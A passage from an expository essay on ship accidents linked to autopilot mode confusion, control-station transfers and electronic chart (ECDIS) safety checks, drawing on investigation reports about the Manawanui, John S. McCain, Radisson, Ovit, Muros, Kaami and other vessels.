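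But the *Manawanui*'s crew did not have to choose between the two explanations. The first step on the ship's bridge cards for a thruster control failure was to switch from autopilot to hand, and the second, if that failed, was to take all thrust off the affected thruster. Although the diagnosis was wrong, the first step would have fixed the real problem, and the second would have stopped the acceleration. The court named the failure to follow the cards as one of the direct causes.

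The crew had scheduled drills for engineering emergencies from 11:00 to 12:00 that day, but witnesses told the court that these did not happen because the ship was so close to the reef. That was a sensible reason to skip a drill that might interrupt propulsion, but it also suggests that the crew should have done the drills on the way to Samoa.

After the ship struck, the crew kept looking for a mechanical fault. They selected backup controls on both thrusters but got no response, and a party that went aft to the thruster room found no damage. At 18:27:34 somebody on the bridge asked about taking the ship out of auto. Nine seconds later the recorder picked up the words "it was in auto and I didn't realise". Nearly thirteen minutes had passed since the levers first had no effect, and the ship had travelled another 365 metres over the reef. The New Zealand Defence Force gave this distance as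 635 metres in its interim summary, but the positions in the final report fit the lower figure, and the first two digits appear to have been swapped.

### "A series of human errors" and twelve other factors

The Chief of Navy summed up the interim findings as "a series of human errors". The final report still attributed the direct causes, without which the accident would not have occurred, to human error. It also identified twelve contributing factors that had made the accident more likely. The court deliberately avoided looking for a "root cause" because it thought this would lead it to focus on one or two causes.

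Training was the factor most directly related to how the officers used the controls. The navy uses a "platform endorsement" to certify that an officer understands a particular ship's systems and handling. The commanding officer, in post since December 2022, did not have the endorsement that the navy's manual required. Neither did the supervisor, who had also not completed all the courses on azimuth thrusters. The officer of the watch had one, but the court found that he had not completed the required courses and so had not been eligible for it.

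So none of the three people with the most responsibility for the ship that evening had a sound endorsement. But another officer, who had both the thruster training and a valid endorsement, came up to the bridge with the commanding officer and was there for ten minutes before anyone suggested taking the ship out of autopilot. He had other things to do, such as watching the water astern and advising the commanding officer, and nobody can say who would have spotted the mode in calmer conditions. Still, his presence is a reason to doubt that proper endorsements for everyone would have been enough.

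Some other factors originated away from the bridge. The navy had never formally released the ship for survey work, and the ship had not completed a full work-up (the exercises that prepare a crew for operations) since entering service. It had reported 20 personnel deficiencies against a crew of 45. The person in charge of planning the survey was unqualified for the job and doing it for the first time, and nobody had loaded a navigation plan for the survey into the electronic chart system. The court also listed haste, weak supervision, and an ill-timed question from the supervisor that the officer of the watch said had distracted him. It described the staff shortages throughout the organisation as "hollowness".

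None of the twelve factors or the recommendations concerns the design of the controls. Asked whether the ship's material condition contributed, the court answered no, having found no evidence of a steering or control failure. That is correct, since nothing broke. But it mattered a great deal that, in autopilot, the equipment would ignore the direction an officer asked for and still deliver the power. Someone chose that behaviour, or failed to rule it out, years before the ship reached Samoa. An inquiry that takes the machine's behaviour as given will naturally produce findings about people and their training. Rear Admiral Golding came nearest to the subject when he blamed a "lack of commonality across the fleet", which he said forces sailors to adapt to new procedures whenever they change ships (New Zealand Defence Force, in announcing the final report).

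The court also had to refer any allegation that might amount to an offence, a threshold it described as low. The separate disciplinary process later led to charges against three officers.

### The *John S. McCain*: three stations and two throttles

The collision of the American destroyer *John S. McCain* involved confusion over which of several control stations was steering. Before dawn on 21 August 2017, the ship was overtaking the tanker *Alnic MC* in the Singapore Strait. The helmsman was handling both steering and propulsion. The commanding officer thought the helmsman was struggling and ordered a second sailor, at the next console (the "lee helm"), to take over propulsion.

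The sailors used touchscreens to transfer propulsion control to the lee helm and unintentionally transferred steering as well. The crew was steering in a backup manual mode, which let one station take control without the other's agreement. The helmsman turned his wheel, nothing happened, and he reported a loss of steering. He had been holding a little starboard rudder to keep the ship straight, and without it the ship began to turn to port, towards the tanker.

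The ship had two propeller shafts, and the touchscreen could link their throttles so that one movement changed both. After the transfer they were not linked, and when the commanding officer ordered the ship to slow down, the sailor at the lee helm slowed only the port shaft. The starboard propeller kept pushing, which turned the ship further to port. Sailors in the emergency steering compartment at the stern then took control and briefly put on port rudder. The ships collided at 05:24, about three minutes after the helmsman's report.

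The collision killed ten sailors, injured 48 and caused over $100 million in damage to the destroyer. PassageMaker's *NTSB Report McCain Collision* reprints the investigators' summary, which describes a "perceived loss of steering", though the rudders had worked throughout. Naval Safety Command's *USS John S McCain Collision* reports that the tanker's bow crushed one sleeping compartment, which then flooded in less than a minute. Two of the twelve sailors there escaped.

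Singaporean and American investigators reached compatible conclusions about the destroyer. The Singapore Transport Safety Investigation Bureau's *Collision Between Alnic MC and the USS John S McCain* (2018) attributes the sudden turn to "a series of missteps" at the controls, as quoted by Marine Link. The Washington Examiner's *'30 seconds': Deadly USS McCain collision could have been avoided* reports the American findings that the crew was unfamiliar with the steering system and that several watchkeepers were severely fatigued. Some of them did not know a collision was coming until it happened.

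Singapore's investigators thought the tanker's crew had done too little, according to Shephard Media's *'Sudden turn' by US warship led to collision*, but the NTSB held that the tanker's master could not reasonably have recognised the danger in time. The NTSB's view seems fairer, because the warship, which had been overtaking the tanker, turned suddenly across its bow.

NTSB's *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* identifies the Navy's lack of effective oversight of the destroyer as the probable cause. The investigators also found that the design of the touchscreen controls had made the sailors' errors more likely. The *Manawanui* report has no finding of this kind. The US Navy both charged the commanding officer, who pleaded guilty to dereliction of duty in 2018, and announced the following year that it would replace the touchscreen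 throttles on its destroyers with mechanical ones.

### A ferry whose levers no longer moved together

Crews on merchant ships transfer control between stations every day. A master usually steers from the middle of the bridge at sea and moves to one side to see the quay while berthing, so propulsion control has to move there too. The Québec ferry *Radisson* is a good case because its owner had recently changed how these transfers worked.

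On the ferry, built in 1954, chains used to join the three sets of engine levers, one at each bridge station, so that moving one moved them all. In 2022 the owner, the Société des traversiers du Québec, replaced the engine and fitted electronic controls that did not link the levers. Before a station could take command, the officer there now had to set its lever to roughly match the lever at the station giving up control. The master had to do what the chains had done, at a point in the voyage when he was also watching the wharf.

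On 18 October 2024 the ferry *Radisson* left Lévis at about 17:18 with 94 passengers and nine crew. About a minute later the master began transferring control from the starboard station to the port one, then walked across the bridge. The transfer failed. The indicator lights were small and hard to see in sunlight, and no sound indicated whether a transfer had worked. The master found out just after 17:22, when he pulled back the lever to slow down and the engine did not respond. The ferry was doing about 10 knots and the corner of the wharf was about 250 metres ahead, less than a minute away at that speed. The bridge team tried the other two stations without success. The ferry hit the wharf at 6.3 knots.

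The first account, as with the *Manawanui*, was of a machine failure. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's case page, *Marine transportation safety investigation M24C0256*, records that the ferry had reported "a total failure of its engine's bridge control system". The board's final report attributed the accident to a failed handoff, according to The Maritime Executive's *Failed Control Transfer Caused Ferry to Hit Dock, Injuring Two*. That headline gives the wrong number of injuries. The board counted five people injured, four passengers and a crew member, and Le Carrefour de Québec's *Le chiffre du jour* (2026) gives the same number.

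In its risk assessment after the engine change, the owner rated hitting a wharf as a high risk and planned to train the bridge crews on the new controls. Investigators found no record of training specific to the system. Several transfers of control had already failed in spring 2024, and in one the ferry struck a dock. Crews asked for clearer instructions and a third person on the bridge, but by October the owner had made neither change.

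A week after the accident, the Société des traversiers du Québec announced in *Retour du service à deux navires* (2024) that it had improved the transfer system and added sound signals.

Control transfers have gone wrong on other ships too. Marine Link describes a ferry with three identical bridge stations that was making 12 knots when its propulsion transfer failed during docking, and says the US Coast Guard later reviewed similar casualties. According to The Maritime Executive's *Control Transfer Error Sent a Trawler Into the Side of a Tug* (2024), the trawler *Kirkella* hit a moored tug at Hull in 2022 after its crew passed control from the bridge to the engine room while the levers that set the angle of the propeller blades did not match. The *Radisson*'s system blocked a transfer between mismatched levers and left the master with no engine control, whereas the *Kirkella*'s allowed one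 and produced thrust the crew had not asked for.

An interlock, which blocks the transfer until the levers agree, therefore replaces one hazard with the other. It is probably still the better choice, because a blocked transfer does no harm if the crew learns of it at once, while unexpected thrust beside a quay can do damage within seconds. But an interlock makes the accompanying alert much more important, and the *Radisson* had no such alert.

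### When taking the wheel caused the accident

The case of the cruise ship *Crown Princess* is a reason for caution about taking manual control when in doubt, the advice that would follow from the *Manawanui* case alone. On 18 July 2006, about a month after entering service, the *Crown Princess* was heading from Florida to New York with an integrated navigation system steering it along a planned track. It was moving fast in fairly shallow water, where ships handle less predictably, and its heading had begun to swing.

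The captain and his deputy adjusted the system's settings and left the bridge before the swings had settled. The second officer, now the senior person on watch, saw the ship turning quickly to port. He disengaged the automatic steering and took the wheel. He turned it first to port, which tightened the turn, and then back and forth between port and starboard. The ship leaned about 24 degrees. Fourteen people suffered serious injuries and 284 had minor ones.

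The NTSB identified the second officer's wheel orders as the probable cause. Contributing factors included the senior officers' inappropriate inputs to the navigation system at high speed in shallow water, and inadequate training in such systems.

The second officer of the *Crown Princess* knew that the automatic system was steering and switched it off on purpose, so this was not strictly mode confusion. But he did not understand what the system was doing or why, and he had to take over when the ship was already turning fast. Moll described this takeover problem from his own investigations. The officers on the *Manawanui* failed to take control, while the officer on the *Crown Princess* took it and made things worse. Both accidents count against the claim that automation removes steering errors, but a rule that prevents the first kind of error could encourage the second.

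### What would help

One remedy is a control that takes over whenever the officer uses it, like the brake pedal in a car. If moving the *Manawanui*'s levers had cancelled the autopilot, the turn would have begun at 18:14:47, more than three minutes before the ship struck. A single, distinct take-over button is a weaker remedy. The master of the *Solong*, a container ship that hit an anchored tanker in the North Sea in March 2025, claimed he had pressed the wrong button when he tried to leave autopilot.

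A control that is easy to take is also easy to take by accident. The helmsman of the *John S. McCain* lost the steering because one station could take it without the other releasing it. In September 2024 the ferry *Ray Stoker, Jr.* lost control of its propulsion in Galveston, Texas, and struck a floating dock. A clip on a window shade's chain had probably touched a "station freeze" button on a touch panel, according to Baird Maritime's *Inadvertent "station freeze" led to Texas ferry collision, says NTSB*. Nobody was hurt, but NTSB's *Contact of Ferry Ray Stoker, Jr. with Floating Dock* puts the damage at $373,800. A lever that cancels the autopilot when nudged could also leave nobody steering a ship while the officer assumes that the autopilot is. Taking control should therefore require a deliberate action and be audible to everyone on the bridge.

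This makes the second remedy, a clearer display of the mode, the more valuable one, and it need not be expensive. The *Manawanui*'s voyage data recorder logged both the thruster angle the officer ordered and the actual angle, which differed from 18:14:47. An alarm that sounded when they differed for more than a few seconds would have given the crew about three minutes' warning. An alarm's wording matters as much as its sound. The electronic chart system did sound an alarm at 18:15:20, but the recorder picked up no comment on it. With a message reading "autopilot is steering", the officer would have known what to do next.

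Drills and procedures are the cheapest remedy, and investigators recommend them most often. After the *Kirkella* accident, British inspectors advised in MAIB's *Safety flyer to the shipping industry* that the people at both stations should check that their settings match at the moment of transfer, and that crews should disconnect the engines from the propellers before transferring control alongside. On the *Radisson*, testing the lever immediately after the transfer might have been enough. The master started the transfer about three minutes before he needed it, so a small movement of the port lever would have exposed the failure while most of the river was still ahead of him.

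Practice seems to help with this sort of problem. In the Odesa simulator trials, far more officers coped with a loss of GPS at the second attempt than at the first. But drills have to continue through crew changes and busy programmes. The *Manawanui*'s crew had a written procedure that would have solved their problem, and nobody used it in the three minutes available.

### Do competent crews manage anyway?

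Many seafarers would reply that this exaggerates the problem. Officers change modes and pass control between stations every day, on thousands of ships, and almost always get it right. MAIB's flyer on the *Kirkella* partly supports them, since the maker had supplied more than 4,000 control systems of that type, most without the optional interlocks. If mismatched transfers were likely to end in collisions, ports would see such collisions regularly. So an accident is as much evidence about the crew involved as about the equipment.

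The reply is right that these accidents are rare, but rare errors add up on equipment that people use constantly. Suppose, for illustration, that a ferry's crew transfers control 40 times a day and fails to notice one bad transfer in 10,000. Even with that excellent performance, the crew would be without engine control about once every 250 days of service. Whether anyone got hurt would depend on where the ferry was and how quickly the crew noticed.

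The *Manawanui* grounding also counts against the idea that competence alone prevents such errors. The officer at the levers lacked some of the required training, and better training would have made a mistake less likely. Yet he had changed modes correctly several times in the 15 minutes before the grounding. He knew the autopilot had to be off before he could steer, but he lost track of its state once, as people do with anything they switch on and off repeatedly, and nothing corrected him in the next three minutes.

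Investigators recorded many wrong turns before ships had autopilots. But a helmsman who turned an ordinary wheel the wrong way would see the bow swing the wrong way almost at once and could reverse the turn. Mode confusion takes longer to discover because people mistake the ship's failure to respond for a breakdown and act on that belief.

Months before the ferry *Radisson* hit the wharf, the crews who handled its equipment daily had asked for clearer instructions and another person on the bridge.

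## Electronic charts: how the route check works and how ships ran aground using it

The officers of the *Manawanui* could not make their ship turn. In another group of accidents, the ships responded to their controls, but the route on the electronic chart crossed a sandbank or a reef. ECDIS can check a planned route for such dangers before departure and warn of them again at sea. In five groundings between 2011 and 2020, crews skipped those checks, misread them or sailed with the alarms disabled, and on one ship the chart had the reef in the wrong place.

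### From depths on a chart to a warning on the bridge

A chart on ECDIS is a database. National hydrographic offices publish it in blocks, or cells, that store each depth, contour, wreck and buoy as a separate object. Every cell suits a particular range of scales, from an overview of a whole sea down to a single berth, so the same sandbank may appear in several cells in more or less detail. Because the depths are data, software can compare them with the depth that a particular ship needs. The comparison depends on a sequence of steps:

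1. The officer obtains the cells for the voyage and loads the latest updates.
2. The officer works out how much water the ship needs. This starts with the draught (how far the hull reaches below the waterline) and adds a margin and an allowance for squat, the tendency of a ship to sit lower when it moves fast through shallow water. The height of the tide may also count.
3. The officer enters the result as the safety contour and the safety depth. The safety contour is the line that triggers the alarm. The safety depth mainly affects the display, where shallower depth figures appear in bold.
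4. The officer marks the waypoints and chooses how wide a corridor to check on either side of the route.
5. ECDIS searches the corridor for charted dangers and lists them.
6. The officer reads the list and looks along the whole route at a suitable scale. A second person, normally the master, then checks the plan.
7. The officer sets a look-ahead zone, an area in front of the moving ship that reaches, say, ten minutes ahead. If the zone touches the safety contour during the voyage, ECDIS sounds an alarm.

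The software only searches the corridor and monitors the look-ahead zone. People do everything else, including entering the numbers both searches depend on. The route check uses the most detailed cell in the system, whatever the display scale, but it ignores everything outside the corridor, so it can miss a rock if the corridor is too narrow.

The rules also require a weaker warning at the planning stage, when the officer has the most time to correct a mistake, than at sea. IMO's performance standards, quoted in MAIB's *Report on the investigation of the grounding of Ovit* (2014), require an alarm, which must be audible, when a ship is about to cross its safety contour. When an officer plans a route across the contour, the standards require only an "indication", which can be silent.

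### A ship that needs 12 metres

The company that ran the tanker *Ovit* told its officers to set the safety contour by adding the ship's draught and squat and multiplying by 1.5. For a ship with a draught of 7 metres and squat of 1 metre, this gives 12 metres. If the chart has contours only at 10 and 20 metres, ECDIS uses the next deeper one, 20 metres. It then treats all water between 12 and 20 metres as unsafe, although the ship could use it.

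| Charted depth | Enough for the ship? | Officer enters 12 m (limit becomes 20 m) | Officer enters 10 m (limit is 10 m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 m | No | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| 11 m | No | Unsafe | Safe, wrongly |
| 15 m | Yes | Unsafe, wrongly | Safe |
| 25 m | Yes | Safe | Safe |

The automatic choice is cautious, which is sensible in open water but works badly if the way into port is a channel 15 metres deep. The alarm sounds as the ship enters, and the screen shows the channel in the same shade as the shoals beside it. Once the ship is inside the 20-metre line, there is no further safety contour between it and an 11-metre patch, so the contour alarm gives no warning of the patch. The officer has to spot it from the bold figures. If the officer lowers the setting to 10 metres to get a usable picture, the 11-metre patch looks safe.

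The Oil Companies International Marine Forum (OCIMF), an industry body, suggests a way round this in its *Recommendations on Usage of ECDIS and Preventing Incidents* (2020). The officer lowers the contour to 10 metres, draws a line by hand around all water shallower than 12 metres, and sets ECDIS to sound an alarm at that line. The master then checks the line. This solves the problem but adds a manual step, and a mistake in drawing the line could put the ship aground.

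In the joint study by MAIB and its Danish counterpart, DMAIB, the difficulty voyage planners mentioned most often was defining safe water with the safety contour. Planners mentioned it whatever model of ECDIS they used, and they asked for more closely spaced contours and live tide data.

### Routes drawn over charted dangers

The *Ovit* ran onto the Varne Bank, a well-marked shallow in the Dover Strait, at 04:34 on 18 September 2013, carrying vegetable oil from Rotterdam to Italy. The third officer, who was on his first contract as a qualified officer, had planned the route three days earlier with no guidance from the master. He checked the plan by scrolling along it and zooming in on each leg. Neither the master nor the second officer, who was still formally the ship's navigator, checked it.

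The ECDIS route-check page listed the risk of grounding on the Varne Bank when MAIB's inspectors opened it with the *Ovit*'s route loaded, and it stated at the top that the route was unsafe. Lower down were the words "no alarms", which referred to the data arriving from the ship's sensors. The inspectors showed the page to the ship's officers, who took those words to mean that the route had no hazards.

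The settings disabled most of the remaining defences. The safety contour was at the factory default of 30 metres. The company's formula called for 13.35 metres, which would have made the 20-metre contour the limit. With the 30-metre setting, crossing the safety contour was routine in the Dover Strait, and the ship had already done it at 02:51 that night. The permitted distance from the planned track was zero, which made the off-track alarm useless. Somebody had set the system never to highlight dangers in the look-ahead zone, which almost certainly switched off the compulsory contour alarm as well. The alarm also could not make any sound, because a software port was not configured correctly. The officers had put up with the silent alarm for a considerable time without reporting it.

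The chief officer on watch was using a general chart meant for a scale of 1:350,000. He had enlarged it until vertical bars appeared across the screen, a sign that important detail may be missing. A more detailed chart, at 1:45,000, was on board. The lookout saw flashing white lights ahead but did not report them. When the ship stopped, the chief officer first assumed a machinery fault, as the crew of the *Manawanui* had, and took 19 minutes to realise that it was aground.

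On the evening of 2 December 2016 the cargo ship *Muros* was heading from Teesport to Rochefort, in France, on a route that the master had checked and signed only after the ship had sailed. According to MAIB's *Report on the investigation of the grounding of Muros* (2017), he asked the second officer to take a shorter way south when he handed over the watch shortly before midnight. She moved several waypoints with the mouse while she was also in charge of the watch, and by 00:25 she was steering the new route, which the master had not seen.

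She checked the route by eye. On a 1:700,000 chart, the new line seemed to run close to the shallows at Cross Sand. When she zoomed in, the system switched to a 1:90,000 chart, which showed that the line was more than a mile clear. Farther north, the line also seemed to run close to Haisborough Sand, but she did not zoom in because she expected a similar margin. The line went over the sand, where the water was less than 5 metres deep in places and the ship drew more than 6 metres.

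When she saved the route, ECDIS automatically checked it and returned more than 3,000 warnings for the berth-to-berth voyage, including one of the grounding risk at Haisborough Sand. She assumed that most concerned the harbour approaches at either end and closed the window.

The look-ahead zone was off at sea. Somebody had also disabled the alarm sound, using software that normally only service engineers can access. The crew thought the ship was better off without the alarms, a common view among officers who hear them constantly. Turning the look-ahead zone back on would probably not have helped on its own. In MAIB's simulations, this model sounded the contour alarm only if the safety depth was at least as deep as the safety contour, and on the *Muros* the safety depth was 7 metres and the safety contour 8.5 metres. MAIB also tried four models from other makers. Some did not accept that combination,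 and some did not let the user turn off the look-ahead zone.

At 02:20 the second officer noticed that the ship had slowed from 10.1 to 9.1 knots for no obvious reason. It had just crossed the 10-metre contour into the area shown in blue on the screen as unsafe water. She did nothing until the ship had almost stopped at 02:48. MAIB thought that the time of night and a very quiet watch had dulled her attention, and that she may have dozed off at times.

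The *Kaami* hit a rocky shoal in the Little Minch, off the west coast of Scotland, in the early hours of 23 March 2020. Its hull was so badly damaged that the insurers treated the ship as a total loss. Under the company's manual, the chief officer planned the route and the master approved it. In port, however, the chief officer was busy with cargo, so the master did the planning, which took him up to two hours. The manual did not cover what to do when the master planned the route himself. According to MAIB's *The grounding of the general cargo vessel Kaami* (2021), the chief officer knew that somebody should make a second check but did not think it was his place to check the master's work.

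The safety contour was set to 5 metres, although the ship drew 5.4, and nobody had changed it in the month since the crew joined. The master placed waypoints with the mouse and did not run the route check. When the investigators ran it, they got 479 errors for the whole route and 15 for the leg on which the ship grounded, including a caution about crossing the safety contour just before the shoal. Both look-ahead options were off and every buzzer was at zero volume. If the look-ahead strip had been on, the alarm would have come three minutes before the ship crossed the contour, about half a mile away at 10.6 knots.

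The chief officer did get one warning, at 01:35, when a fisherman radioed that the *Kaami* was heading into "shoal waters". The chief officer thanked him and said he would alter course in a few minutes. He then made the planned 10-degree turn at the next waypoint, and the ship ran aground at 01:41. He evidently believed that the plan already dealt with the shoal.

### A safe route and a silent alarm

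The bulk carrier *CSL Thames* ran aground in the Sound of Mull, in western Scotland, on 9 August 2011 after the officer of the watch left a safe planned route. The ship was carrying 28,962 tonnes of stone. The officer, the ship's third officer, turned early to keep clear of a sailing boat and then turned further to avoid a second small vessel. MAIB's *Grounding of CSL Thames in the Sound of Mull* (2012) found that both vessels would have passed clear if he had kept to the plan.

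The look-ahead zone extended ten minutes ahead of the ship, and the grounding warning appeared on the screen at about 10:18. The ship struck at 10:25, which gave him about seven minutes, or 1.4 miles at 12 knots. But the display was to his right while he was looking ahead and at the radar, and he last looked at it before he began the turn. The warning made no sound because nobody had connected the unit to a loudspeaker or buzzer. MAIB thought he might have missed an audible alarm anyway, because loud music was playing on the bridge.

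The third officer felt no need to check the ship's position himself because he knew the system was supposed to raise an alarm if the ship was running into danger. This is an example of automation bias, the tendency to miss a problem because a machine did not flag it.

The safety contour was wrong too. The ship had a draught of 10.63 metres and squatted by about 0.9, and the tide added 1.4 metres to the charted depths. It would therefore touch bottom where the chart showed:

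10.63 + 0.9 − 1.4 = 10.13 metres

The crew had set the safety contour at 10 metres. With that setting, a ship approaching gradually shelving ground would have run aground before it reached the contour. The warning came in time only because the look-ahead zone reached the contour well before the hull did.

### When the chart is wrong

The electronic chart on the Dutch freighter *Nova Cura* contained an error that better settings would not have corrected. On 20 April 2016 the ship, carrying 4,400 tonnes of steel products, ran at operating speed onto Lamnas Reef, north of the Greek island of Lesbos, and became a total loss. According to the Dutch Safety Board (2017), the chart in the ECDIS gave a depth of 112 metres at the ship's position. The chart showed the reef about 0.2 nautical miles (some 400 metres) from its true position.

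The crew had prepared a voyage to Izmir that passed west of Lesbos. When the destination changed to Aliaga, they entered new waypoints for a route north of the island but made no further preparations. According to the Board's conclusions, as set out by the Nautical Institute, they did not consult the sailing directions (books that describe coasts and their hazards), made too little use of the lights ashore that mark safe sectors, and did not check how reliable the chart was. If the ship was close to its planned line when it struck, a check corridor of more than 0.2 miles on each side would have included the reef's charted position, and the officers might have given it more room.

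Electronic charts carry a grade, the category zone of confidence, for the accuracy of their positions and depths. In category C, for example, a charted position may be wrong by up to 500 metres, which is more than the error off Lesbos. OCIMF advises officers to allow for the grade when they calculate how much water the ship needs.

The grade itself can be wrong. The bulk carrier *Universal Durban* grounded off the Indonesian island of Serasan, and the *MV Universal Durban Final Safety Investigation Report* (2024) found that the data did not meet the accuracy limits for the grade shown on the chart. The scale of the chart in use was also unsuitable. The investigators addressed their recommendation to the East Asia Hydrographic Commission, a body of chart-making offices, rather than to the crew.

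OCIMF also describes how some charts store a whole reef as a single point, so a route can pass at what looks like a safe distance from the point and still cross the reef. An officer can guard against this by checking other sources, but those can be wrong too. In March 2020 the tanker *Key Bora* hit a boulder near a pier on the Isle of Skye. The Press and Journal's *Maps didn't show boulder which grounded chemical tanker near Skye* reports that the crew had preferred a local survey to ECDIS because it appeared accurate, but that the survey did not show the boulder.

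These cases are the clearest examples of relocated error in the chart record. Somebody surveyed or encoded the seabed wrongly, probably years before, and the officer of the watch could not see the error on the screen. A paper chart based on the same survey would have shown the same false depth, though, so this kind of error is not unique to electronic charts. ECDIS changed how precisely ships use the data. An officer who knows the ship's position to within a few metres from satellites may be tempted to pass closer to a reef whose charted position is wrong by 400 metres.

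### Errors made at the planning desk

In most of these groundings the decisive mistake came long before the ship was in danger.

| Ship | Who made the route | Second check | Time from error to grounding | Danger on the chart? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *CSL Thames* | Third officer left a safe plan | None of the change | About 15 minutes | Yes |
| *Ovit* | Third officer | None | About three days | Yes |
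| *Nova Cura* | Crew, after a change of destination | No new preparation | Since the change of route | Yes, but misplaced |
| *Muros* | Second officer | None of the new route | Less than three hours | Yes |
| *Kaami* | Master | None | More than 29 hours | Yes |

The *Ovit* and the *Kaami* both stayed close to the unsafe tracks their officers had planned. The *Ovit* was 202 metres from its track when it grounded. An officer who judges progress by the ship's distance from the track will see nothing wrong, and an off-track alarm measures the same distance. The *Royal Majesty*'s off-track alarm had the same weakness, but in that case the planned track was safe and the position the alarm used was wrong.

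Officers could also plot an unsafe course on a paper chart. The bulk carrier *Lowlands Maine* ran onto the Varne Bank in 2006 after one officer set a course to return to the track and the next forgot to turn when the ship reached it. ECDIS plays no part in MAIB's short account of that accident. But to plot each fix on paper, the officer had to look at a chart with a fixed scale and all its depths printed on it. On ECDIS, the ship's position appears automatically and the display can leave out depths, so an officer can go through an entire watch without looking at the seabed in detail.

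Australian figures support this. The Australian Maritime Safety Authority's bulletin *Navigation Safety* (2021) counts 11 groundings with navigational causes among regulated Australian vessels from 2016 to 2020. The 16 issues it identifies were inadequate passage planning (seven), poor navigational practices (five), poor watchkeeping (three) and unapproved software (one). The sample is small, and investigators may find planning errors more easily than lapses of attention because a bad route stays in the computer.

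The bulletin also describes the *Kea Trader*, a container ship lost off New Caledonia in July 2017 after a minor change to its route. The new track ran over an isolated danger. The crew had zoomed in so far that the danger symbol appeared off the track, and they thought the route was safe. Nobody independently checked the route, the route-check function was off, and the audible alarm was muted.

Similar accidents have kept happening. In July 2021 the cargo ship *BBC Marmara* ran aground on an island in the Little Minch, the same waters where the *Kaami* was lost 16 months earlier, and suffered significant hull damage, according to MAIB's *Grounding of general cargo vessel BBC Marmara* (2023). With its report, MAIB issued a safety flyer about the bypassing of navigational safeguards, a theme common to its investigations, according to its *BBC Marmara report and safety flyer published* (2023).

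The *Amadeus Gold* grounded at the end of 2024. The Maritime Disciplinary Court of the Netherlands (2026) heard a case in February 2026 in which the inspector alleged that the person in charge lacked the required detailed charts and navigated on a coastal chart alone. The person in charge filed a defence.

The most recent example is the cruise ship *Coral Adventurer*, which struck a reef in Papua New Guinea at about 8.5 knots while approaching a narrow, poorly marked harbour. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's preliminary findings, reported by the shipping news site gCaptain in 2026, the chief mate had added a waypoint on ECDIS hours earlier to smooth a tight turn round an island. Like the changes on the *Muros* and the *Kea Trader*, this was a small edit to an existing plan. The sequence closely matches the earlier cases, although the bureau's preliminary account does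 not establish causes.

A late change to a route is risky because it seems too small to need a new plan, and ECDIS makes it quick. To move a waypoint on a paper chart, the officer had to erase a line and draw a new one across the printed depths. On the *Muros*, the officer moved four waypoints with a mouse, probably in a few minutes.

### The warning was usually there

These groundings can also be used to defend ECDIS. On the *Ovit*, the *Muros* and the *Kaami*, the route check identified the place where the ship grounded, and on the *CSL Thames* the warning was on the screen seven minutes before impact. Of the five ships, only the *Nova Cura* had a chart with a false depth where it struck. The *Ovit*'s system compared the ship's draught with every depth along 2,700 miles of route, which no paper chart could have done. On this view, the crews did not use a protection that their predecessors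 never had. These cases show that ECDIS could find the danger, but accident statistics are needed to show whether it has reduced groundings overall.

The defence is strongest for the *Kaami* and weakest for the *Muros*. If an officer needs five seconds to read and dismiss each warning, the *Muros*'s 3,000 would have taken more than four hours, longer than the ship had left before it grounded. The 15 warnings for the *Kaami*'s last leg would have taken little more than a minute. Both systems held the information, but a danger buried among thousands of trivial entries is of little practical use to an officer also keeping watch. The second officer of the *Muros* knew she could check one leg at a time, but she preferred to check by eye because so many of the warnings had seemed irrelevant.

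Training is the usual remedy, but the officers of the *Ovit*, *Muros* and *Kaami* had all taken both the general ECDIS course and instruction on their own model. The *Ovit*'s master took his training with junior officers and was embarrassed to ask questions. The *Kaami*'s master thought the screen showed too much information but was not confident enough to change the settings. Inspections also missed the problems. Ten days before the *Ovit* grounded, an oil-industry inspector reported that its passage plan was well prepared. An internal audit of the *Kaami* a month before its loss found nothing wrong with its voyage planning or use of ECDIS.

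Steve Clinch, then MAIB's Chief Inspector, put part of the responsibility on the equipment in his foreword to the *Ovit* report. He wrote that systems certified as meeting the rules would still run with key safety features disabled, and that if a system lets people work in a substandard way, some of them will. The simulations after the *Muros* grounding support his view. Some makers had already blocked the settings that silenced the alarm on that ship, so whether an approved system accepted an officer's bad settings depended on the model.

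The *Kaami*'s ECDIS could also have run the route check automatically, testing each leg as the master placed its waypoints. That option was off.

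## Why officers switch off chart warnings

The crew of the *Muros* thought their ship was better off without its chart alarms. MAIB's inspectors kept finding silent alarms on grounded ships, but they could not tell from the accidents alone whether those crews were unusually careless or most ships sailed with their alarms silent. To find out, MAIB and DMAIB sent investigators to sea on ships that had not run aground.

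### What the investigators saw on 31 ships

MAIB and DMAIB's *Application and usability of ECDIS safety study* (2021) was prompted by groundings since 2008 in which crews navigated mainly by ECDIS but did not use it as its designers and regulators had intended. Between February and July 2018, the investigators sailed on 31 ships of various types in European waters, watched officers work and interviewed 155 users. They worked from a list of topics but let the officers talk freely. The voyages lasted one to four days, according to a report on the interim findings by the seafarers' union Nautilus International.

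Users all agreed that seeing the ship's position in real time made navigation safer. Officers who had worked with paper charts said the main benefit was the time saved, because they could watch the traffic instead of plotting fixes. Nearly all the masters of paperless ships told MAIB and DMAIB that they would not return to paper. Officers also liked overlaying the radar picture on the chart, because a matching coastline confirmed the ship's position at a glance. This check does not depend on satellites alone, but some port inspectors did not accept it and wanted to see positions plotted by hand.

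Officers valued the warnings much less. Alerts were the most common annoyance in both planning and watchkeeping, and they became more frequent in pilotage waters, where officers needed to look out of the window. Some officers left the alarm limits unset, and some muted the sound or, where the software did not allow muting, disabled the sounder. Others left the sound on and acknowledged each alert without investigating it. The heads of the agencies that published the study wrote in MAIB's *Collaborative study on the application and usability of ECDIS published* that most operators disabled the alarms or ignored the alerts.

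The safety contour caused similar trouble. Some planners did not know how it differed from the safety depth. Many used the company's standard values, or values that had worked on earlier voyages, whatever waters they were in. Officers were reluctant to change a setting on watch because they were not sure they could restore it.

Officers also had trouble finding settings in the menus. One second officer said he sometimes gave up looking for one and waited for a colleague. A ferry's third officer searched the manual for "guard zone" and found nothing, because the maker called it "lookahead". Most users asked the ship's passage planner when they had a problem and opened the manual only as a last resort.

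Crews also satisfied the rules without following their purpose. On some ships where the paper chart was officially the main means of navigation, officers steered by ECDIS and plotted positions on paper "for the record". They often ignored the ECDIS safety features because the system was officially only an aid.

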